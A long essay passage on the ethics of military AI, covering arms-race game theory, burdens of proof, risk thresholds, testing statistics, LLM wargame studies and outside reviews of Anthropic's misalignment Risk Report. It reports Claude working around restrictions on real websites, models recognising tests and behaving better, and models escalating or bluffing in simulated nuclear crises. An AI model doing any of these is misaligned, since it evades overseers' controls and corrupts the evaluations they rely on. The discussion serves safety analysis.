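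This is why Hickey prefers limits on weapons to limits on models. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors could count them, read their serial numbers and watch crews destroy them. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could change the software after they left. A neighbour can see that an interceptor has a short range and cannot hit a town, which is better evidence of defensive intent than a promise about its software.

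### If we do not build it, somebody worse will

The argument from rivals is the main argument for building AGI itself:

1. Somebody will build AGI before long, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage.
3. The rival most likely to win would use that advantage much worse than we would.
4. We can get there first and keep control of what we build.
5. So we should build it as fast as we can.

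Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes mostly about superintelligence, which he expects soon after AGI, and compares its military importance to that of nuclear weapons. He wants a national effort, with tight security against Chinese spies. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

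When advocates of a race argue for premise 1, they nearly always have China in mind. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The US government has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A secret state programme is also possible. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and an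 American crash programme could make that claim true.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the argument's premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments know this, but rejects its conclusion. It argues that an American project would threaten China's survival, so China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. Chinese spies could shrink the American lead by stealing the research, and if they failed, China would have even more reason to attack. An advantage that nobody could match would also require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

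An attack is probably the least certain of these dangers. Rendall and colleagues think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. They think the danger would rise if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The argument about time is stronger because it does not depend on guessing what China would do. The faster AI must improve for premise 2 to hold, the harder it is to believe premise 4.

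Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could still decide to build. Suppose it believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control, it will build because that carries the lower risk.

This decision depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese project would also lose control one time in ten. Holding back then leads to a 2% chance that humanity loses control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Building is better only if losing control is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, which would bring the two disasters closer in severity. But people could live under it and perhaps escape it, which extinction would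 rule out.

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on defining AGI, proposed a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter states from seeking dominance. They also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to make more chips at home. They warn that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

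A threat of sabotage can deter a state only if its rivals can tell when it has gone too far. A missile launch is obvious, but a dangerous training run may look like an ordinary one from outside. Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and that the next step, bombing a nuclear power's data centres, could start the war the strategy is meant to prevent.

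Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who ran the experiments on automation bias, argue in "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that by chasing superintelligence the United States risks falling behind in adopting existing AI. If they are right, even someone who cares only about beating China should doubt premise 2, because a country can invent a technology first and still use it badly. Their argument is weaker if AI improves fast enough to make years of careful adoption obsolete.

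In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) wants democracies to win the race to AGI and avoid the dangers of winning it. Following Aschenbrenner, Zweibelson thinks a lead of three to six months may be too short to proceed carefully, but one or two years might be enough. Zweibelson also predicts that people will not understand how AGI works, or notice if it turns against them. In that case, an extra year would help only if researchers used it to find a way to detect such a turn. Zweibelson also recognizes that a country close to AGI may be vulnerable only in the months before it can use the technology, which could tempt a nuclear-armed rival to strike first. A large and obvious lead would increase that temptation.

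### Two states and a shared risk

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simple model to show that whether this description is correct depends on the risk of losing control of the AI.

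Suppose two equally capable states, A and B, can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one state wins and keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If the winner loses control, both get −90. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives A's average payoff followed by B's, for a low and a high risk of losing control.

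| What they do | 2% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A builds, B pauses | 8, −11.6 | −10, −26 |
| A pauses, B builds | −11.6, 8 | −26, −10 |
| Both build | −1.8, −1.8 | −18, −18 |

At a 2% risk, A should build whether or not B does. If B pauses, A gets 8 by building and 0 by pausing, and if B builds, A gets −1.8 by building and −11.6 by pausing. B reasons the same way, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both build and end up worse off than if both had paused.

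At a 20% risk, building alone gives A an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −90, which averages −10, so A should pause if B pauses. If B builds, A should still build, because pausing would let B win without protecting A from B's mistakes. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both states pause and one where both build, and both states prefer the first. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

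With these payoffs, the change comes at a risk of 10%. That figure depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. If losing control were 99 times as bad instead of nine, a 1% risk would be enough. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the figure, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused.

People disagree about which column is more realistic. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. But governments act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly perceive this one, and point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration has cited competition as a reason not to regulate. If one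 government accepts the 2% column and its rival accepts the 20% column, the first will build, and the rival will then build too.

Verification can help only at the higher risk. At 2%, A would cheat even if it were certain that B was complying, so an agreement would need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. At 20%, A would comply if it were confident enough that B would too. If q is the probability that B pauses, pausing gives A an average of −26(1 − q) and building gives −10q − 18(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above about 44%.

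Verification that is far from perfect can therefore still keep both sides to an agreement, as Katzke and Futerman argue. But the confidence needed rises quickly near the threshold, reaching about 90% if the risk is 11%. It also rises with the fear of losing. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, A would need to be about 62% sure of B at a 20% risk.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could achieve this confidence. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and inspectors could use whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They assume such a project would look different from civilian AI, but Hickey gives good reasons to doubt this, since companies also build huge data centres to train and run commercial models. So inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing, which might expose military or commercial secrets.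 Katzke and Futerman reply that the danger is great enough for states to accept some exposure. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make checking harder.

Roussel and colleagues model states that differ in capability, as real states do. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, and a state that pauses makes safety its priority and can still win later. The harm from losing control is C times the value of a safe win. Suppose two evenly matched states expect the winner to take everything and are fairly certain that capability decides who wins. Under the model's formulas, a mutual pause is then stable once C reaches about 1.6, but each state would pause while its rival races only if C reached about 8.9.

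A state whose lead gives it an 88% chance of winning does better by pausing once C reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader has room to be careful. But a leader who slows down for safety may also tempt a reckless rival to try to catch up.

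Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a related result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. They find that states tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks. When the risks are greater, states may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so their model can be used to compare building fast with building slowly, but not to judge whether anyone should build AGI at all. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

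### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that the information inspections provide can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams of varying skill race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the winner's care determines the chance of avoiding disaster.

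Suppose skill and care both run from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, two teams will each choose a care level of 1/2, giving a 50% chance of disaster, while five will each choose 1/5, giving an 80% chance. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

Now suppose every team knows the others' skill levels. The team in second place has nothing to lose and will drop all precautions if that could win the race. The leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. If skill levels are random, two teams are on average 1/3 apart, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. With five teams it rises from 80% to 83%. Knowing everyone's skill lowers the risk when one team is far ahead, since a lead of 0.8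 means only a 20% chance of disaster, but close races are common enough that the average risk goes up.

Less hostility between teams also helps. If they minded a rival's safe success only half as much, a leader could take twice as much care with the same lead. An important limit of the model, which Roussel and colleagues try to remove, is that no disaster in it is worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. A team therefore never has reason to stop, even if the disaster would kill everyone.

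This result affects how inspections should be designed. A state that has agreed to pause needs to know whether its rival is building, but it may be safer if it doesn't know how close the rival was. Hickey suggests that states should inspect the abilities of each other's AI models, as they once flew over each other's bases under the Open Skies Treaty. These inspections could reassure two states that both wanted to stop, but if the states were still racing, they could also learn that they were nearly level, which is when they take the least care in this model of the race.

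### Joining a race and starting one

A justification shows that an act was right. An excuse accepts that the act was wrong, or at least regrettable, but explains why the person deserves less blame. Someone who robs a bank because a gang is holding his family has an excuse that the gang itself cannot use.

In the 20% column, a state may have this kind of excuse if it builds because its rival is already building, but not if it started the race, because pausing would have been better for both. The state that started the race also can't use its rival's reaction as an excuse, since it caused that reaction. This is a problem for American advocates of a race because, judging by the public evidence, the United States would be starting it.

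The payoffs also leave out people who live in neither state, such as those in Brazil or Nigeria, who would share the disaster if either side lost control. So even if building is a state's best reply, that shows only that building is in the state's interest. To justify building, the state would also have to show that it is right to impose the risk on everyone else.

The excuse for joining holds only if the rival is really building, the state has offered to stop if the rival stops, and joining leaves the state better off than staying out. If a rival building alone would run a 10% risk of losing control, staying out is worth −18 with the payoffs in the table. Joining gives each side an even chance of winning, so only the shared risk of losing control counts, and joining is better only while that risk stays below 20%. If the two sides cut so many corners that the risk more than doubles, the state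 would have done better to stay out. If the state considers losing to the rival worse, the limit rises. It is 32.5% if losing is worth −30, and it disappears only if losing is as bad as losing control.

The United States also has more than two choices. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the country to prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it, by making its systems more resilient and countering rivals' military uses of AI. This wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence that escaped control, but it would make coming second less harmful.

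Companies sometimes use the excuse about one another, saying that a less careful laboratory will win if they stop. The excuse is weaker when the companies are in one country, because the government can impose the same rules on all of them at once. A company that cites its competitors while lobbying against such rules is helping to create the competitive pressure it complains about.

A justification can also stop applying. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

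## How much risk is acceptable, and what proof of safety would be enough

A state that builds a general-purpose AI system for war, or a company that sells one to hospitals, puts at risk people who had no say in the decision. The burden of proof can fall on the builder to show that the risk is acceptable, or on the people exposed to show that it isn't. Who bears this burden matters most when evidence is scarce, because that side will then usually lose.

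US law has put the burden of proof on companies in some cases and on the government in others. Since 1962, drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Under a 1976 law on industrial chemicals, the government had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before banning it. Regulators spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, which causes cancer, but in 1991 a court threw out most of the ban because it found their case inadequate.

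An AI developer looks more like the drug company. It knows the most about its system, can test it, gains from selling it and can stop. None of this is true of the people exposed to the risk. A ministry might object that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to a ban. That objection is fair, so the amount of proof required matters, and moral philosophers disagree about how much the developer must provide.

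### Three standards applied to one project

A hypothetical country of 50 million people is considering a general-purpose model to coordinate its air defences and advise its leaders in a crisis. Its experts estimate that, over the first ten years, the model has a 60% chance of saving 3,000 citizens who would otherwise die in attacks and a 40% chance of making no difference. They also estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance over the same period that the model's bad advice will start a war that kills 10 million people, half of them at home and half in a neighbouring country of the same size.

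The country could instead buy several narrow systems. These would save 1,200 lives on average, with no appreciable risk of starting a war.

| Standard | Rule | If the general model is the only option | If narrow systems are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Choose whatever has the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the expected harm | Build it | Buy the narrow systems |
| Precaution | If a project could cause a catastrophe, do not start until its builders have shown that the risk is acceptably low | Do not build it yet | Buy the narrow systems |
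| Reasonable rejection | Impose a risk only under a principle that nobody affected could reasonably reject | Disputed | Buy the narrow systems |

On the first standard, the general model saves 1,800 lives on average and causes 1,000 deaths, for a net gain of 800 lives. This is a good reason to build it if the alternative is nothing, but the narrow systems save 1,200. The result also depends on the chance of an unprecedented war, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two. If that chance were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the model would cause 2,000 deaths on average and do more harm than good.

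Defenders of precaution start from this uncertainty. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 probably comes from people who want the project, and if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths rise to 10,000. An equally large mistake about the benefits would matter much less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of precaution can forbid every option. If weak air defences would tempt an enemy to start an equally terrible war, rejecting the project could cause a catastrophe too. The ministry would then have to compare the two risks, much as it would under the first standard. Precaution gives clearer guidance when one option avoids catastrophe without giving up much, as the narrow systems do here.

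The third standard comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. The general model lowers each citizen's chance of dying in an attack by 36 in a million and raises their chance of dying in a war by 10 in a million. A person in the neighbouring country faces only the added risk. If the general model is the only option, a ban raises each citizen's overall risk of death by 26 in a million, which is more than the 10 in a million that each neighbour would avoid. Neighbours could still argue that it is worse to put someone in danger than to leave someone unprotected. If narrow systems are available, giving up the general model raises a citizen's risk by only 2 in a million, so the neighbours' objection is clearly stronger.

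Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to discount a person's complaint about a risk by the probability of the harm. Ignoring probability would rule out flying an aeroplane over a village. But if they discount fully, each neighbour's complaint about an unlikely disaster stays tiny however many neighbours there are, even if the disaster would kill millions of them together.

### Whether general intelligence is a liability

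One argument for putting the burden on builders applies only to AGI. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz of the Stuttgart Media University argues that general intelligence may be bad for whoever has it:

1. The case for AGI assumes that general intelligence is extremely valuable.
2. If we measure value by how long living things last, the evidence does not support this.
3. General intelligence is also the only survival strategy that creates threats to its own species, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics.
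4. It does this by its nature, because a general problem-solver can change the world in ways it cannot predict. Even an AGI that shared human goals would have this flaw.
5. So anyone who wants to build AGI has to show that the risks are manageable.

To support premise 2, Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived the extinction of the dinosaurs tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Among mammals today, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

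One objection is that survival is the wrong measure. People value intelligence for understanding, medicine, art and justice, and few would trade human history for a billion more years of bacteria. Klotz partly accepts this, but replies that the practical case for AGI, that it will solve urgent problems, is a claim about survival. That seems wrong, because a hospital that buys a better diagnostic system wants its patients to live longer and suffer less, and doesn't need a view about the next million years. Klotz makes a stronger point in asking whether the benefits of intelligence are worth the risk of extinction, since extinction would end those benefits too.

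The comparison with horseshoe crabs is also uneven, because it sets a whole group of species against a single species. Mammals as a group go back more than 200 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts roughly a million, so humanity's 300,000 years is too short to count as either success or failure. Cyanobacteria, which are on Klotz's own list, are an exception to premise 3. They have survived for about three billion years, but they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them and may have helped cause a global ice age.

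Klotz thinks the best objection is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Species without general intelligence, such as horseshoe crabs, can't do this. Klotz answers that people have invented new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. The last century supports this, but one species' record over a century is weak evidence for a law about all general intelligence.

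Premise 4 is the most useful part of the argument for military AI. A system that can design a vaccine probably knows a lot about designing a disease, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the two abilities. But Klotz's defense of this premise refers to systems with "real-world agency", which a builder can withhold, so someone could accept the whole argument and still build tool AI.

The conclusion is plausible without the evolutionary history. The possible harm is irreversible and the builders are choosing to risk it, which is reason enough to ask them for proof of safety. Klotz also urges caution because AGI might be conscious. If it were, its makers would owe it a decent life, much as parents owe one to a child, even if it posed no danger to anyone.

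### How safe is safe enough

"Acceptably low" has to be defined with a number, and engineers in other fields have had to find one. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished individual risk from societal risk. In current usage, individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once.

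The imagined project passes easily on individual risk but fails on societal risk. It adds about 1 in a million a year to each neighbour's risk, well below the upper limit of 100 in a million that Starr proposed for nuclear power. For societal risk, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that kills 10 million should have a yearly chance below one in a billion. The project's chance is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times that limit. The British rule wasn't written with wars in mind, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

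Engineers also set limits for the equipment that prevents accidents. Under one common scheme, a protective system at the lowest "safety integrity level" may fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 times. The 10% error rate that Israeli officers reportedly accepted for Lavender would barely qualify for the lowest level. The comparison is loose because Lavender is not a safety device, but it gives some idea of how low the officers' standard was.

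Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has set such limits for AI through democratic debate, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own instead. A company may promise, for example, that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving a probability. Talk of a race with China then weakens these standards further. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. On this view, a company that both measures the risk and decides to accept it has taken over a public decision about how many deaths are tolerable.

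They are right that the numbers are missing, but they are less convincing when they treat the danger that a model will undermine human control as speculation. Claude has already worked around restrictions on real websites, though it did little harm. That kind of failure is also hard to fit into traditional safety engineering, which starts by listing the ways each part can break.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, but Regan and Davidovic want armies to compare a weapon with a person doing the same job. That comparison is useful to a commander choosing between an analyst and a model, but an average can hide a societal risk. For example, two targeting teams might each mistakenly kill 100 civilians in a year, one in scattered incidents and the other in a single night after a software update.

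### What a guarantee would take

Aguirre's guarantee for autonomous tools has two parts, a stated chance of failure and a reason to believe it. The reason can come from an understanding of how something is built instead of from trials. A bridge engineer, for example, relies mainly on what is known about steel. But nobody understands a general-purpose model well enough to calculate its failure rate from its parts, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

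If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly find the value of p that makes this chance 5%, called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and treat anything higher as ruled out. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 times, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one trial fails. Even that rate may not be low enough. US forces carried out about 340 strikes a day on Iran, and at that pace a system that failed once in 100,000 strikes would fail about every ten months.

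Testing the imagined country's risk of war this way would take 30,000 decades without a war, so the experts would have to break the risk into steps. They might estimate a 1 in 10 chance of a serious crisis, a 1 in 100 chance that the model gives disastrous advice in it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the leaders follow that advice. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000. Testers can measure the second step with a few hundred simulated crises, but the other two depend on politics and on how much leaders trust the model. The steps may also be linked, because the model is most likely to be wrong in the fastest and most confusing crises, when leaders have the least time to check its advice.

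The arithmetic is valid only if trials are independent and future use resembles them. Both conditions often fail for general-purpose models. Testers might write 1,000 scenarios and reword each one 300 times, for a total of 300,000 trials. But if the model treats every version of a scenario alike, they have learned about as much as they would from 1,000 trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

An enemy can make failures more common than random testing suggests by looking for the inputs that cause them. A fault that appears once in a million random trials can happen every time if someone knows how to trigger it. The tests also don't cover new tasks, as with the warehouse reports in a dialect that the integrator had never tried. A new version of the model may have different faults. The old results are still some evidence if the change was small, but the customer often can't tell whether it was.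 Running a full set of 300,000 trials takes a month at 10,000 a day, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A missile seeker cannot recognise a test, so a clean test record is easier to trust.

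### Models in simulated crises

Researchers use simulations to study how a model would behave in a crisis, because they can't test it in a real one. In an influential early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models play eight invented countries over 14 turns, from three different starting situations. All five models tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

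*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three models broke the rule of distinction by attacking civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a force's choice of model affects how much legal risk it takes. The models also grew more tolerant of civilian harm as a conflict went on, with Drinkall's score for this rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with single questions would miss this change.

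These results look worse than those in WARBENCH, where the leading closed models mostly complied with the law. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. Neither could have shown that a model was safe enough to use. Even if all 90 of Drinkall's simulations had been free of failures, the failure rate could still have been as high as 3.3%.

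In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. The 30 available moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the software replaced a move with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose move was replaced knew about the accident.

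No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced their level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but happened, and the models showed little sign of the nuclear taboo that has restrained human leaders since 1945.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that had one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne describes one model as seemingly passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. The number of games is small, but a defence ministry that had tested that model only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

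Simulations cannot show how often a model would behave this way in real use. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, with no adviser to argue with them and no population at risk. People also behave differently in games. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game involving senior officials, limited nuclear strikes reportedly grew into a simulated war that killed hundreds of millions, yet no leader has used a nuclear weapon in reality since Nagasaki. Payne's game had no human players, so it is hard to tell whether the models were more reckless than people would have been in it. Payne mentions an earlier study by Lamparth and others that compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

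Simulations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a model bombs a civilian target in one run, its developer knows that it can do so and can look for the cause, but the developer learns much less from 90 runs in which the model behaves well. A ministry should therefore use simulated crises to reject models, and should not approve one for wartime use mainly because it did well in them.

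### Legal weapons review

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, though not a party, has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. They consider its normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier can murder someone with it.

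The United States has additional rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes to its software. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development begins and again before deployment. The directive exempts some types from this review, such as human-supervised defences against sudden mass attacks on a base, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency.

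These rules are sensible, but they depend on people who can do the testing. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut about half its staff. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to evaluate generative AI, could have adapted the rules to general-purpose models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force tested general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it.

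A general-purpose model has no single expected use, so a reviewer can't say which targets, places or civilians to consider. A model that summarises reports may also go unreviewed, because it is not a weapon and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. The words "means or method of warfare" in Article 36 are broad enough to include software that recommends targets, but governments don't all interpret them that way.

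Khlaaf and Myers West compare testing general-purpose AI with certifying aircraft. Regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, and there is no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, good scores on puzzles do not show that a model can gather intelligence or direct forces.

As with the conditions for just preparation for war, a state could deal with much of this by reviewing each use separately and repeating the review whenever the model, the task or the users changed. This would be slow and expensive for a force that wanted to use one model for 500 jobs. But the force would need to review only the uses that could contribute to an attack, and it should be able to list those before it uses the model for them.

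### What outside reviewers can now confirm

A model that is safe for one job may still act against its users' wishes in others. Developers call this misalignment, and reviews of single uses would not catch it. Anthropic's Risk Report is one of the most detailed public attempts to show that this danger is small. It runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. The company now rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

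Anthropic supports the rating with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The company states the claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low", so nobody can check them against a threshold like those for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West would deny that these claims make a safety case, which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

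METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of these claims in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from models in use in July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

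This finding would satisfy the moral standard of expected benefit, which relies on a best guess, because METR's best guess is favourable. It would fail the precautionary standard, which requires the builder to show that the risk is low, because the reviewers found that Anthropic had not shown it. The reviewers' guess also depends on the limited capabilities of current AI models. Models are improving very quickly, so that reason will stop holding, and the risk needs to be reassessed whenever they become more capable.

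METR found signs of this in the report's section on the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

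The assessment was also not meant to cover most military uses. Anthropic mainly asked whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, especially inside the company. An air force that wants to know how often a model leaves families out of a summary would have to run its own trials.

Outsiders have limited ways to check Anthropic's claims. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about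 risk, but a government or customer that wanted to check them would have to ask Anthropic for the evidence.

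## Who has the authority to permit or refuse development

METR's reviewers could judge Anthropic's evidence, but they had no power to stop the company from releasing a model. Knowing whether something is safe does not give anyone the authority to permit or refuse it. A surgeon who correctly believes an operation would save a patient still has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Authority also does not depend on deciding well, since a parliament can have the right to buy a weapon that turns out to be useless.

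People debating military AI often confuse technical expertise with the authority to decide how a system is used. An engineer who knows a model's faults can come to feel entitled to decide where an army uses it, and a minister who commands the army can mistake the engineer's warning for a challenge to ministerial authority.

Refusing to take part in a project requires much less authority than stopping everyone else from carrying it out. Engineers and companies have a good claim to refuse, but only governments have much of a claim to forbid a project, and only within their own borders, even though the risks extend beyond them. The imagined country's parliament could perhaps accept a small risk of war on behalf of its own citizens, but the neighbours who would share that risk have no vote there.

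### What engineers can refuse

Forge thinks engineers have a duty to refuse weapons work. Someone who disagrees can still accept that engineers have a right to refuse it, since their labour is their own.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, which then used AI to find objects in drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It withdrew the pledge in 2025, as The Intercept notes, and two Google executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI. The protest changed the company's policy for about seven years, and only because so many employees protested at once.

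Google's pledge might not have covered much of what the company now sells to the Pentagon anyway. Google could have argued that the pledge did not apply to a general-purpose model, because the model's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Such a model falls outside Forge's definition of weapons research for a similar reason.

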